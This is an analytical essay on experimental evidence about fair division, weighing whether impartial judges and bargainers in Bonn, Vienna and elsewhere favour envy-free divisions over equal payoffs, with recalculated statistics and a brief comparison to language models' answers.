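All three models depend only on who ends up with how much money, but people respond to more than that. When Todd Cherry and colleagues had dictators earn the money by answering quiz questions and made their choices anonymous even to the experimenters, more than 90 per cent kept everything. Nicholas Bardsley compared a game in which dictators could give money to the other player with one in which they could only take it. If people cared only about the final payoffs, anyone who gave in one game would take nothing in the other, but significantly more people gave than refrained from taking.

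The models also treat every participant's money as equally valuable. Pablo Brañas-Garza asked students to divide 15 euros with people in poor countries. When the students knew nothing about the recipients, they gave less than 10 per cent on average, after he had excluded the most generous answers as empty talk. They gave 62 per cent when they knew the recipients were poor, and 82 per cent when the gift would arrive as medicine. These choices were hypothetical, but students who divided real money gave 86 per cent when the gift would be medicine. An equal split of laboratory money may seem fair only because participants know of no difference in need.

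Experiments that use only money also can't separate envy in Foley's sense from inequality. Economists sometimes describe Fehr and Schmidt's $a$ as a measure of envy, but $x_j - x_i$ measures only how much richer the other person is. A model based on Foley's idea could replace that difference with $v_i(A_j) - v_i(A_i)$, which is how much person $i$ would gain by swapping bundles. When the bundles contain only money, the two expressions are equal, so both versions would fit every choice in Berlin, Munich and Zurich equally well. None of the distributions offered in those experiments was envy-free.

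The two versions differ when people divide goods. In Herreiner and Puppe's three-person example, the division with payoffs (45, 45, 45) has no inequality, so Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives each person a utility of 45. The version based on swaps subtracts $\tfrac{5}{2}a$ from person 3's utility, because person 3 would gain 5 by taking good A from person 1. If the 5 units of money go to person 3 instead, the payoffs are (45, 40, 50). Nobody would then gain by swapping, but Fehr and Schmidt's formula subtracts $\tfrac{15}{2}a$ from person 2's utility, because person 2 is 5 units behind one person and 10 behind the other.

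## Do impartial judges choose envy-free divisions?

Herreiner and Puppe gave impartial judges a questionnaire about conflicts of this kind. The judges were 267 students in Bonn, who answered it in 2001 at the end of three university classes. Of these, 158 were in their first two years of economics, 51 were studying law, and 58 were more advanced economics students taking Puppe's course on theories of distributive justice.

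For each problem, the students saw a table of values and filled in who should get what. They could throw away any of the goods or money. Yaari and Bar-Hillel had offered a short list of divisions, but these students had to construct their own. Three people and four goods allow 256 possible divisions, and six goods allow 4,096, so the students may have overlooked a division they would have liked.

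### Throwing a good away

The first problem has only two people.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 49 | 46 | 5 |
| Person 2 | 47 | 48 | 5 |

Giving A to person 1 and B to person 2 gives them payoffs of 49 and 48. If person 2 also gets C, the payoffs are 49 and 53, but person 1 values B and C together at 51 and so envies person 2. If person 1 gets C instead, person 2 envies person 1. Every division that gives out all three goods leaves someone envious.

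Most students (70.4 per cent) threw C away. Only 23.2 per cent gave it to person 2, although that helps person 2 without making person 1 worse off. In Engelmann and Strobel's experiment, only one student in 30 made two other people poorer when nobody gained, but the loss there was 10 marks out of 29, compared with 5 units out of 102 here.

We can't tell whether the students who discarded C were avoiding envy or inequality, because discarding C both removes the envy and cuts the gap between the two people from 4 units to 1.

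Another problem had three people, three goods that everyone valued at about 30, and a fourth good worth 7 to each of them. Again most students (64.4 per cent) threw the small good away, and their division gave the three people values of (32, 33, 32) without envy. Another 16.5 per cent chose a perfectly equal division, which gave (31, 31, 31) but left all three envious. These choices don't show that students preferred envy-freeness to equality, because everyone is better off at (32, 33, 32). A student who liked equality, but not enough to make everyone worse off to remove a one-unit gap, would have chosen the same division.

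### Perfect equality against envy-freeness

In the next problem the equal division and the envy-free one give different people an advantage.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

| Goods for persons 1 / 2 / 3 | Payoffs | Envy-free | Pareto optimal | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
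| C / A / B and D | 45, 45, 45 | no | no | 26.2% |
| B / C / A and D | 47, 48, 43 | yes | yes | 26.2% |
| B / A / C and D | 47, 45, 52 | no | yes | 12.7% |
| B / A and C / D | 47, 93, 20 | no | yes | 9.0% |

The equal division and the envy-free one tied, with 70 students each. Students who chose the envy-free division may only have been avoiding waste, since the equal division isn't Pareto optimal. But the division with payoffs of 47, 45 and 52 isn't wasteful either, and only half as many students chose it, even though it has a larger total than the envy-free one and gives the worst-off person more. This is some evidence that envy mattered, but it is weak because the envy-free division also has a smaller gap between the highest and lowest payoffs, 5 units instead of 7.

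A later problem, also with four goods, is a harder test for equality.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 48 | 4 | 3 | 45 |
| Person 2 | 25 | 20 | 40 | 15 |
| Person 3 | 2 | 1 | 45 | 52 |

| Goods for persons 1 / 2 / 3 | Payoffs | Envy-free | Pareto optimal | Chosen by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D / A and B / C | 45, 45, 45 | no | no | 32.6% |
| A / B and C / D | 48, 60, 52 | yes | yes | 28.1% |
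| A / C / D | 48, 40, 52 | yes | no | 18.4% |
| A / B / C and D | 48, 20, 97 | no | yes | 7.9% |

The equal division's only advantage here is equality. The division that pays (48, 60, 52) is better for all three people and satisfies both envy-freeness and the maximin rule. Yet about a third of the students chose the equal division, lowering the three payoffs by 3, 15 and 7 units to avoid a gap of 12. This is better evidence of inequality aversion than anything in the Berlin experiment, where concern for the poorest could usually explain the same choices. Their choice also counts against envy-freeness, because the equal division leaves persons 1 and 3 envious. However, some students may have treated the table as a puzzle and felt they had solved it when they found three equal sums.

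Support for perfect equality was much lower in a problem with six goods, which only the 216 economics students received.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D | Good E | Good F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 20 | 32 | 3 | 25 | 15 |
| Person 2 | 26 | 7 | 23 | 20 | 2 | 22 |
| Person 3 | 24 | 17 | 6 | 21 | 30 | 2 |

Half of the students gave B and C to person 1, A and F to person 2, and D and E to person 3, which gives them 52, 48 and 51 units respectively. 9.3 per cent chose the division that gives everyone 45. The popular division is envy-free, has the largest total and is best for the worst-off person, so we can't tell which of these the students cared about. Their choices do show that many judges will give up perfect equality when everyone gains and the gap is only 4 units. But the equal division is also harder to find among 4,096 possibilities than among 256, which may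 explain part of the difference in results between the two problems.

### Favourite goods first

The questionnaire asked students to explain their choices, and most described a procedure. They nearly always started from the people and gave each person the good that person valued most, whereas the utilitarian rule gives each good to whoever values it most. The remaining students mostly wrote about equality.

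The difference shows in the problem where a third of the students chose perfect equality. Giving each good to whoever values it most leads to payoffs of 48, 20 and 97, and 7.9 per cent of the students chose this. Giving each person their favourite means A for person 1, C for person 2 and D for person 3, and 18.4 per cent did this and threw B away. Throwing B away is very hard to explain by any of the criteria, because person 2 values it at 20, nobody else values it at more than 4, and giving it to person 2 would leave the gap between the richest and the poorest unchanged at 12 units. The choice makes sense if the students thought they had finished once everyone had their favourite.

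Students can arrive at an envy-free division without comparing one person's bundle with another's, which complicates the case for envy-freeness. If each person gets only the good they value most, nobody envies anybody. The same procedure leads to the most popular divisions in the two problems where students threw a small good away. In the six-good problem, it leads to (52, 48, 51) if the leftover goods go to whoever values them most. In the problem that ended in a tie, persons 2 and 3 both like C best. Giving C to person 2, who values it more, and the two leftover goods to person 3 produces the envy-free division.

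The procedure may appeal to people for a reason close to Foley's, since it considers what each person wants and ignores how much anyone else would enjoy it. But the popularity of these divisions is not independent evidence that people look for envy and try to remove it.

Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that language models made similar choices. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each of the ten problems 100 times. The models' explanations often described handing out goods one at a time to people who valued them highly, which tends to produce envy-free divisions or large totals. In the problem where a third of the students chose perfect equality, only one of the models' 400 answers did. When the researchers supplied a list of divisions to choose from, GPT-4o and Claude mostly picked the perfectly equal one.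 This makes me suspect that the students in Bonn would also have chosen equality more often if they had not had to find the equal division themselves. All four models date from 2024, and newer ones may answer differently.

### The same payoffs with and without envy

Only one of the ten problems gave students a choice between two divisions with identical payoffs. It had five goods, and both divisions gave payoffs of (40, 52, 52).

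| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D | Good E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 40 | 2 | 3 | 25 | 30 |
| Person 2 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 26 | 26 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 26 | 26 | 12 | 26 |

Person 1 gets A in both divisions. The division is envy-free if person 2 gets B and D and person 3 gets C and E. If person 2 gets D and E and person 3 gets B and C, person 1 envies person 2.

Of the 216 economics students, 60 (27.8 per cent) chose the envy-free division and 27 (12.5 per cent) chose the other. These were the two most common answers. In the 2004 version of their paper on bargaining, Herreiner and Puppe calculated that a split at least this lopsided would happen only about three times in 10,000 if students had no preference between the two.

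So something other than payoffs influenced the students, but it may not have been envy. A student who works through the table from left to right and settles ties in favour of whoever comes first would give A to person 1, B to person 2, C to person 3 and D to person 2, then E to person 3, who has only one good so far. The student would reach the envy-free division without thinking about envy. Only five students gave envy-freeness as their reason. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that the idea may guide people even if it is too abstract for them to put into words. That is possible, but a student who followed the columns would not have mentioned envy either.

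Herreiner tested this problem and several like it in a separate questionnaire, reported in an unpublished 2007 paper. According to Herreiner and Puppe, respondents again chose the envy-free division significantly more often in a number of these problems. They give no figures, so it is hard to judge how strong the preference was. Still, a result that recurs across different tables is less likely to be explained by a quirk in the layout of one of them, so Herreiner's questionnaire is the best support for the view that envy-freeness matters to impartial judges when nothing else separates the options.

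### Five units of money

When envy-freeness and equality conflict directly, the students' answers are much clearer. One problem was the same as the three-person example with 5 units of money, except that person 1 valued B at 30 and C at 25, which does not affect the argument. The money could again either equalise the payoffs or remove person 3's envy.

More than 80 per cent of the students (223) gave A to person 1, B to person 2 and C to person 3. Of these, 65.9 per cent gave all the money to person 2, which made the payoffs equal, and 15.2 per cent gave it all to person 3, which removed the envy. Most of the rest split it. Another 15 students gave both A and C to person 3, as a utilitarian would, and gave person 1 only money, either some or all of it.

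Hardly anyone can have chosen equality here by following a simple procedure. Persons 1 and 3 both like A best, so a student who started by giving people their favourites would give A to person 3, who values it more. Only 19 students did so.

The problem doesn't separate equality from the maximin rule, since giving the money to person 2 also helps the poorest person most. It also favours equality over envy-freeness, because removing an envy of 5 units creates a gap of 10 units between persons 2 and 3. A judge who minded a unit of envy exactly as much as a unit of inequality would therefore choose equality. The answers show that most judges don't give envy priority over equality, but the split might have been different if the envy had been severe and the gap small.

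Adding money can also make judges less likely to choose an equal division of goods. Herreiner and Puppe repeated the problem in which a third of judges had chosen (45, 45, 45), but swapped the labels of two goods and added 7 units of money. Support for the equal division of the goods fell to 22.5 per cent, and support for the division worth (48, 60, 52) rose to 32.2 per cent. The money could reduce the gap between the richest and poorest person in the second division from 12 to 6.5, and nearly everyone who chose that division gave most of the money to the two poorer people. This fits a concern for inequality better than a concern for envy, because the division was already envy-free without the money.

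Most of the 60 students who stayed with the equal division wasted some or all of the money. In Herreiner and Puppe's full data, 20 of them discarded all 7 units. Another 24 gave 2 units to each person and discarded the seventh, although the instructions allowed them to split it.

### Law students and students of fairness

The law students were less attached to equality than the economics students. Among students who chose one of the two tied divisions, 68 per cent of the law students and 46 per cent of the economics students chose the envy-free one. The law students also more often preferred (48, 60, 52) to (45, 45, 45). In Munich and Zurich, economics students were less likely to choose equality, but there the larger total left a poorer person worse off, whereas (48, 60, 52) is better for everyone than the equal division. Only 51 law students took part, and their choices differed significantly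 from the economics students' in only half of the eight problems they answered.

People seem to neglect envy-freeness even when someone has explained it to them. The 58 students on Puppe's course had learnt what it meant, though only for divisible goods. In the problem with 5 units of money, the appendix shows that 8 of them removed the envy by giving all the money to the envious person, while 38 used it to make payoffs equal. In the other two classes, the figures were 26 and 109. In both cases, fewer than one in five students chose to remove the envy.

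They did seem to do better in the problem with two divisions that pay the same, where 24 chose the envy-free division and 8 the other, compared with 36 and 19 in the first-year and second-year class. The 2004 paper took this as a sign that people can learn to value envy-freeness, but the published article finds that the difference between the classes could easily be chance.

The one significant effect of the course appeared in a problem in which students imagined themselves as one of three people. Under the most popular division of the goods, they would envy someone else unless they gave themselves all 9 units of the money. Of the students who had taken the course, 21 per cent gave themselves most of the money, compared with 12 per cent of those who had not. Herreiner and Puppe conclude that learning about envy-freeness changes people's choices only when they are the ones who envy. That is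 a lot to conclude from one result, because they made ten such comparisons and there was about one chance in five that at least one would look this significant by luck. The course may also have given students a justification for acting in their own interest. In general, imagining themselves as someone in the problem made little difference to what students chose.

### One plough for three farmers

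Economists have also tested envy-freeness in Belgium, Burkina Faso and Indonesia, where Schokkaert, Devooght and colleagues (2007) questioned 758 first-year students for *Allocating an indivisible good. A questionnaire-experimental study of intercultural differences*. In the questionnaire, an aid organisation gives a plough to John, Peter and Mark, who work on the same farm, but only one of them can use it. John could produce an extra 120 kilograms with it, Peter 60 and Mark 30. Between 94 per cent of students (in Indonesia) and 99 per cent (in Belgium) agreed that John should have the plough. The students then chose one of eight ways to share the extra harvest.

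Each man's bundle here is either the plough, with a duty to compensate the other two, or the compensation. Suppose that Peter and Mark each receive $t$ kilograms. If Peter took John's place, he would produce 60 and pay out $2t$. He envies John unless

$$t \ge 60 - 2t, \quad \text{that is,} \quad t \ge 20.$$

John would rather have the compensation than the plough if $t$ is above 40. So the division is envy-free whenever Peter and Mark each get between 20 and 40 kilograms.

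In a second version, Peter could produce 90 kilograms and Mark only 24. Peter now needs at least 30 to be free of envy, and Mark must receive as much as Peter to avoid envying him. Mark therefore gets more than he could have produced alone with the plough. Someone who thinks people deserve only what they can produce will object.

Schokkaert and colleagues found that a majority supported envy-free divisions, but that the majority was small when envy-freeness conflicted with this idea of desert. The result looks more favourable to envy-freeness than the Bonn questionnaire, but some of the support could come from a preference for equality. Giving each man an equal share of 40 kilograms is envy-free in both versions, so a student who cared only about equality would have counted as a supporter of envy-freeness. This matters most for the Belgian students, who were the keenest on equal shares.

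## Do bargainers agree on envy-free divisions?

The judges in Bonn had no personal stake in the divisions. Herreiner and Puppe (2009) gave similar problems to 204 people, mostly students of economics, business and law, between May 2001 and November 2002. These participants had to agree on a division and earned only what it gave them.

Of the 204 bargainers, 96 worked in pairs and 108 in groups of three, anonymously and by computer. In nearly every round, their screens showed what the goods were worth to each member of the group in an experimental currency, the Taler. Bargainers clicked on goods to build a proposal, sent it, and could argue for it in a chat window. When all the proposals in a group matched, everyone had to confirm, and a single refusal reopened the bargaining. Pairs had 10 minutes for each of five rounds, groups of three had 12 minutes for each of four, and a group that ran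 out of time earned nothing for that round. No two people bargained together more than once. A session took about 75 minutes and paid about 9 euros.

As in the three-person example, the same good had different values for different people. The pairs divided four goods, and a good's value depended on which others came with it. One player valued B alone at 7 Talers and C alone at 3, but the two together at 75. Herreiner and Puppe say in a companion study, which shares some of this data, that they chose such values to make people look at whole bundles. This also made it hard to start by giving each person their favourite good, as most of the judges had described doing.

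### What the groups agreed on

Pairs reached agreement in 228 of 240 attempts, and groups of three in 135 of 144. The table shows the percentage of agreements that met each criterion, as Herreiner and Puppe report it.

| | Pareto optimal | Envy-free | Both | Most equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 85% | 51% | 39% | 70% |
| Threes | 92% | 31% | 27% | 70% |

Two of these figures need correcting. The 70 per cent for pairs covers only the eight rounds in which the bargainers knew the money values, but a count of the agreements listed for those rounds gives 150 of 183, or 82 per cent. The 2004 version of the paper reported 84 per cent. The 31 per cent for groups of three includes 12 agreements in which the money reduced envy without eliminating it. Excluding them leaves 30 envy-free agreements out of 135, or 22 per cent.

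Even the corrected figures are a poor measure of how much people care about envy, because they depend on which problems Herreiner and Puppe chose. In the fourth round of one series, 1 of the 22 agreements between pairs was envy-free. In the fifth round, with the same people in new pairs, 21 of 23 were. Nearly every pair chose the most equal division in both rounds, but that division left someone envious in the fourth round and no one envious in the fifth. A study with more problems like the one in the fifth round would have found a much higher share of envy-free agreements.

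The figure for groups of three has a similar problem, because no envy-free division was available in two of their eight rounds.

### The same equality, with and without envy

Herreiner and Puppe used this contrast to isolate the effect of envy. Six of each pair's ten rounds included a nearly equal division, with a gap of 1 Taler between the partners, and a less equal one, with a gap of 17. Both were Pareto optimal. Only the less equal division was envy-free in three of these rounds, and only the nearly equal one was in the other three. The table shows one round of each kind from the series just described.

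| Round | Person 1's goods | Person 2's goods | Payoffs | Envy | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | C and D | A and B | 46, 47 | Person 1 values A and B at 60 | 21 of 22 |
| Fourth | A and C | B and D | 55, 38 | None | 1 of 22 |
| Fifth | A and B | C and D | 45, 44 | None | 21 of 23 |
| Fifth | A and D | B and C | 36, 53 | Person 1 values B and C at 60 | 0 of 23 |

Here are the totals for all six rounds.

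| | Equal division leaves someone envious | Equal division is envy-free |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 62 | 66 |
| Rival division | 4 | 0 |
| Any other division | 4 | 4 |
| All agreements | 70 | 70 |

When equality conflicted with envy-freeness, pairs chose equality 62 times and the envy-free division 4 times. The envious partner would have gained about 10 Talers by switching to the envy-free division, but the other partner would have lost about as much and could refuse.

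Herreiner and Puppe also conclude that envy-freeness has a small effect of its own, because the equal division did slightly better when it was envy-free. They report a chi-squared test with a p-value of 0.0423. This means that if envy made no difference, a contrast at least this large would turn up about 4 times in 100. They don't show the calculation, but it follows from the four counts in the first two rows of the table. If envy made no difference, each column should have about 64 equal divisions and 2 rival ones. The test adds up the squared departures from those numbers, each divided by the expected number:

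$$\frac{(62-64)^2}{64}+\frac{(66-64)^2}{64}+\frac{(4-2)^2}{2}+\frac{(0-2)^2}{2}=4.125,$$

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.042.

Almost all of that total comes from the rival divisions, and there were only four of them. The chi-squared test is an approximation that works badly with such small expected numbers. Fisher's exact test, which Herreiner and Puppe used for other comparisons in the companion study, avoids the approximation by asking how often chance would put all four rival divisions in the same column:

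$$2\times\binom{66}{4}\Big/\binom{132}{4}\approx 0.12.$$

This is close to the one-in-eight chance that four coin tosses all come out the same. Someone who had predicted the direction in advance could halve the figure to 0.06, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The published test also leaves out the eight agreements on other divisions. Herreiner and Puppe hypothesised that, if envy-freeness played no role, pairs would choose the most equal division equally often in both situations. A direct chi-squared test of this hypothesis, comparing 62 of 70 with 66 of 70, gives a p-value of about 0.23.

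The 2004 version gives a smaller figure, 0.0161. This is $(62/66)^{66}$, the probability that 66 out of 66 pairs choose the equal division if the true rate is exactly 62 in 66. But that rate is an estimate from a small sample, and the calculation treats it as certain.

All these tests also treat the 140 agreements as independent, although they came from 96 people who each took part in several rounds. Herreiner and Puppe found that repeated versions of a problem gave much the same results, which is somewhat reassuring. The pairs are at most weak evidence that envy-freeness matters. The finding that equality matters far more doesn't depend on these tests.

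### Using money against envy

Each group of three shared three goods and some money, and every good had to go to someone. Two rounds used the same values as the three-person example, in which person 3 gets C and would gain 5 by swapping it for person 1's A, but with 8 or 17 Talers to share. Groups could split the money in whole Talers and could throw some away.

With 8 Talers, half of the 16 groups that agreed gave everyone exactly 46. With 17 Talers, 12 of 17 groups gave everyone exactly 49. To remove person 3's envy, a group had to give person 3 at least 5 Talers more than person 1, and none of the 33 groups did.

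The groups with 17 Talers provide the better test, because removing the envy would have reduced equality less for them than it did for the judges. Splitting the money 2, 8 and 7, for payoffs of 47, 48 and 52, would have left a gap of only 5 instead of 10, but no group did so.

In two other rounds, person 3 valued A at 60 and C at only 38. When the group had 13 Talers, it could remove envy by giving A to person 3, B and 6 Talers to person 2, and C and 7 Talers to person 1, for payoffs of 60, 40 and 38. All 15 groups that agreed gave A to person 1 instead, and ten of them gave everyone 41. The envy-free division had a higher total than this equal division, 138 against 123, but person 1 would have received 3 Talers less and person 2 would have received 1 Taler less, while person 3 gained 19.

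When they could split the money, 66 groups reached agreement. Three of these groups gave person 3 more money than person 1, which reduced person 3's envy without removing it.

Herreiner and Puppe then required all the money to go to one person, as Gary Charness had suggested. One of these problems comes close to an ideal test of envy-freeness. If each person gets the good that the most equal division assigns them, everyone has 45, and 5 Talers are left. Whoever gets the 5 Talers has 50, and the other two have 45. Equality, the total payoff and the maximin rule therefore don't favour any of the three recipients. Only envy-freeness does, because person 3 envies person 1 unless the money goes to person 3.

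Sixteen groups divided the goods this way. Six gave the money to person 3, six to person 2 and four to person 1. If they had picked the recipient at random, person 3 would have got it about five times, so there is no sign that the groups used a secondary criterion, though its effect should be visible in this situation.

A similar problem gave a more favourable result. Four of the five groups that divided the goods in the corresponding way gave the money to person 3. Herreiner and Puppe treat this as significant evidence for envy-freeness, but five agreements is a very small sample. The two problems together give 10 out of 21. Chance would give 7 on average, and would produce 10 or more about one time in eight.

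The second problem had another envy-free division with exactly the same payoffs, and more groups chose it.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goes to person 3 | C and 5 Talers: 45 | B: 45 | A: 50 | 11 |
| A goes to person 1 | A: 45 | B: 45 | C and 5 Talers: 50 | 4 |

Neither division leaves anyone envious, so envy can't explain a preference between them, and neither can any theory that looks only at payoffs. Herreiner and Puppe suggest that people think about the goods first and the money second. If A goes to person 3, the goods alone leave person 1 behind with 40, and the money then helps the poorest. If A goes to person 1, the goods alone make everyone equal, and the money then makes them unequal. The procedure that the judges described would also explain the preference. Persons 1 and 3 both like A best, and person 3 values it more, so person 3 gets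 it. On either explanation, how people reach a division seems to matter as well as the outcome, although with 15 groups the split could still be chance (the paper's one-tailed p-value is 0.059).

The strongest support for envy-freeness came from a problem where the envy-free division also made one person better off at nobody's expense. Nine of 16 groups chose this division, with payoffs of 38, 38 and 60. Three groups chose payoffs of 38, 38 and 45, which are closer together but worse for person 3 and no better for anyone else. In a similar problem with slightly different values for person 2, the same division of the goods and money left person 2 envious, and only 4 of 18 groups chose it. But it also gave person 2 a lower payoff, 34 instead of 38, so Herreiner and Puppe admit that they can't tell whether envy made the difference.

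### A secondary criterion?

Herreiner and Puppe conclude that people first look for divisions that are equal and Pareto optimal, and that envy-freeness matters only when these two criteria leave more than one division to choose from. They call it a "secondary" criterion and suggest that it is too abstract and complicated to have more influence. Later researchers have repeated this conclusion, including Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2022) in *Hide, Not Seek*.

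The part of the conclusion about equality is well supported, but the part about envy-freeness rests more on the questionnaire than on the bargaining. In the questionnaire, when two divisions had the same payoffs, more judges chose the envy-free one. Among bargainers, the evidence that envy-freeness played even a secondary role consists of a p-value that depends on the choice of test and the results of four groups out of five in one problem. The problem best suited to reveal such a role provided no evidence of it.

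However, the laboratory setting may have made bargainers less likely to use envy-freeness, and not only because the goods were just tokens for cash. Herreiner and Puppe suspect that laboratory experiments make it unusually easy to compare people, and here everyone could see the others' payoffs on the screen. Heirs dividing furniture each know how much they would like the piano, but not how much a sister would. Checking for envy requires knowing only one's own preferences, so envy-freeness might guide people better when they know little about each other. Herreiner and Puppe raise this possibility but did not test it. Their rounds with rankings and no money values removed only part of the information, and bargainers there compared ranks instead.

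### What people accept and what they think fair

The 2004 version compares the bargainers with the impartial judges on nearly the same problem, the one based on the three-person example. Among the judges, 55 per cent used the money to equalise payoffs, as did 10 of the 16 groups. Another 19 per cent of the judges gave the envious person more of the money than the person they envied, but no group did. Herreiner and Puppe think that bargaining draws attention to other people's payoffs, while an arbiter's neutral role makes such comparisons less pressing.

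A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that bargaining filters out minority views. Suppose that 19 per cent of bargainers, like 19 per cent of judges, wanted to use the money against envy. They would be a majority in fewer than one in ten random groups of three. Even if a majority always got its way, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 16 groups used the money this way. The actual chance was higher, because a single member could block an agreement. So the bargainers may have held much the same views about fairness as the judges.

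Hosseini and colleagues warn that concern for one's image and social pressure may encourage equal agreements when people bargain. Concern for image should have been limited in Bonn, because partners never learned each other's identities. But social pressure may have remained, since a bargainer who wanted 55 Talers for themselves and 38 for their partner still had to ask that partner to agree.

The clearest measurement of the gap comes from a Vienna study in which people divided only money, so envy in Foley's sense had no separate role. In *Dividing justly in bargaining problems with claims*, Gächter and Riedl (2006) described two people who had been sharing 2,490 units according to performance until the budget fell to 2,050, and asked 59 students what a neutral arbitrator would consider a fair new division. Another 80 students bargained in pairs over such a budget for real money, after a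 general knowledge quiz had decided who held the larger claim. If a pair failed to agree within 15 minutes, neither person got anything from the bargaining.

| Claims on the old budget | Better performer's share of the new budget: judged fair | Better performer's share of the new budget: agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,640 and 850 | 65.2% | 57.3% |
| 1,980 and 510 | 75.4% | 58.5% |

When the claims were more unequal, judges gave the better performer about 10 percentage points more, but the bargainers' agreements hardly changed. In a control group with no quiz and no claims, every agreement was an equal split.

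Gächter and Riedl explain the difference partly by what happens if bargainers fail to agree. Both get nothing, however well they did in the quiz, which makes an equal split an obvious compromise. Bargainers also differ in toughness and tend to confuse what is fair with what benefits them. The bargainers in Bonn faced the same pressures, so some of their agreements on equal payoffs may reflect a fear of getting nothing as well as a belief that equality is fair.

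## When do bargainers give up gains to keep shares equal?

In 2010, Herreiner and Puppe published a paper about 192 people who divided four goods in pairs. In some rounds, the partners saw what every bundle was worth to each of them in Talers. In others, they saw only how each partner's bundles ranked, from best to worst. Pairs in Bonn saw the Taler values in eight rounds. In six of these, the most equal division was also Pareto optimal, so agreeing on it wasted nothing. The other two rounds used a problem in which the most equal division was wasteful, and this problem is central to the paper.

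Forty-eight pairs faced the wasteful problem with money values, and 43 of them reached an agreement.

| Goods for persons 1 / 2 | Payoffs | Total | Pareto optimal | Envy-free | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D / A and C | 45, 45 | 90 | no | yes | 22 |
| A and D / B and C | 46, 75 | 121 | yes | no | 19 |
| A and B / C and D | 66, 40 | 106 | yes | yes | 2 |

The 22 pairs that kept the equal split turned down (46, 75), which would have paid both partners more. At 24 Talers to the euro, person 1 gave up about 4 cents and person 2 gave up 1.25 euros. The utilitarian and maximin rules both favour (46, 75), so neither can explain these pairs' choice.

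Fehr and Schmidt's formula can. Person 1 would be 29 Talers behind, so the larger division is worth $46 - 29a$ to them, and they prefer the equal split if

$$46 - 29a < 45, \quad \text{that is,} \quad a > \tfrac{1}{29}.$$

Even a slight dislike of being behind is enough to make person 1 prefer the equal split to (46, 75). Person 2 would gain 30 Talers from the unequal split and end up 29 ahead, and would prefer the equal one only if $b$ were above $\tfrac{30}{29}$, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out. In the population they assumed, 70 per cent of people in person 1's place would want the equal split. Only 51 per cent of the agreements were equal, but the formula doesn't predict which partner will give way. Person 1 would still take (46, 75) over nothing unless $a$ was above about 1.6, so a person 2 who held out for the unequal split could often have got it.

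Charness and Rabin, by contrast, found that people who were ahead gave positive weight to the other person's payoff, while people who were behind gave it a weight of about zero. With those weights, person 1 prefers 46 to 45, and person 2 prefers 75 to 45 even with some concern for person 1. Charness and Rabin's model can describe a dislike of being behind, as a negative weight, but they found little evidence for one.

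Charness and Rabin, in *Understanding Social Preferences*, also thought that retaliation could explain why people in earlier experiments gave up money to reduce inequality. In Bonn, a partner who kept demanding 75 may also have provoked retaliation.

Envy in Foley's sense could also explain the refusals. When the payoffs are 46 and 75, Person 1 would rather have the other person's bundle, B and C, which Person 1 values at 53. But only the division that pays 66 and 40 avoids both envy and waste, and just two pairs chose it.

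### A rule that starts from equality

Herreiner and Puppe proposed a rule they called "conditional Pareto improvement from equal split". Bargainers start with the most equal division and keep it if it is Pareto optimal. If it isn't, they move to a division that is better for both, provided this doesn't create too much inequality.

The rule explains why only 2 pairs chose (66, 40) while 19 chose (46, 75). If pairs had been indifferent between the two, a result this lopsided in favour of (46, 75) would have happened about once in 10,000 times. Both divisions are Pareto optimal, and (66, 40) has a slightly smaller gap, 26 Talers instead of 29. But it gives person 2 less than the 45 they have under the equal split, so bargainers who start from there have no reason to move to it. However, (46, 75) also has a larger total, as Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge, and it leaves the worse-off person with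 46 instead of 40. A pair could prefer it for either reason without considering the equal split.

### Rankings instead of money

Partners who saw only rankings compared ranks much as the others compared Talers. In one round, one division gave each partner their eighth-best bundle, and no other division was better for both. Of 23 pairs, 19 chose it. In another round, the division with equal ranks gave each partner their tenth-best bundle, and three other divisions were better for both. The first gave the partners their seventh-best and eighth-best bundles, and the other two gave one partner their sixth-best and the other their ninth-best. The ranks add up to 15 in all three, but 21 of 24 pairs chose the first and none chose the other two.

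These bargainers seldom gave up a gain to keep the ranks equal. One round resembled the problem with 45 and 45, since only one division was better for both partners than the equal one. The equal division gave each partner their ninth-best bundle, while the better one gave one partner their eighth-best and the other their sixth-best. Seventeen of the 24 pairs chose the better division, two chose the equal one and five chose another. In the eight rounds where equal ranks were wasteful, only about 3 per cent of the 186 agreements were on the equal division.

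Herreiner and Puppe suggest that people tolerate unequal ranks because a difference in rank may not mean a difference in money. Two bundles a few places apart could be worth almost the same, whereas 46 and 75 Talers are plainly different. If so, knowing the exact amounts of money would make it harder for bargainers to reach divisions that benefit both. In *Fairness has less impact when agents are less informed*, buyers made sellers take-it-or-leave-it offers, and the experimenters varied who knew how much there was to share. Fairness had less impact when participants knew less, which fits this explanation.

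The size of the gain may matter as well. Person 1 knew that (46, 75) was worth only one extra Taler to them. Someone who moves from their ninth-best bundle to their eighth-best doesn't know what the step is worth, and may hope it is worth a lot. So the two problems differ in more than whether the partners knew the money values. Herreiner and Puppe could not have settled the matter by hiding the values in the original problem, because it has no single most equal division by rank. The partners' ranks are three places apart however they split the goods two and two.

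### How much does the rule explain?

The rule fits 92 per cent of the 183 agreements in the rounds with money values and 93 per cent of 209 agreements in the rounds with rankings. These figures are weaker evidence for the rule than they look. In the six money rounds where the equal division was Pareto optimal, following the rule just meant choosing equality. The other 43 money agreements come from the problem in the table, where the rule permits both popular answers. Herreiner and Puppe say that "too much" inequality varies from person to person, so a pair that keeps (45, 45) and a pair that moves to (46, 75) both follow the rule. A population in which some people want equality and others want to help the worse-off partner would produce the same agreements.

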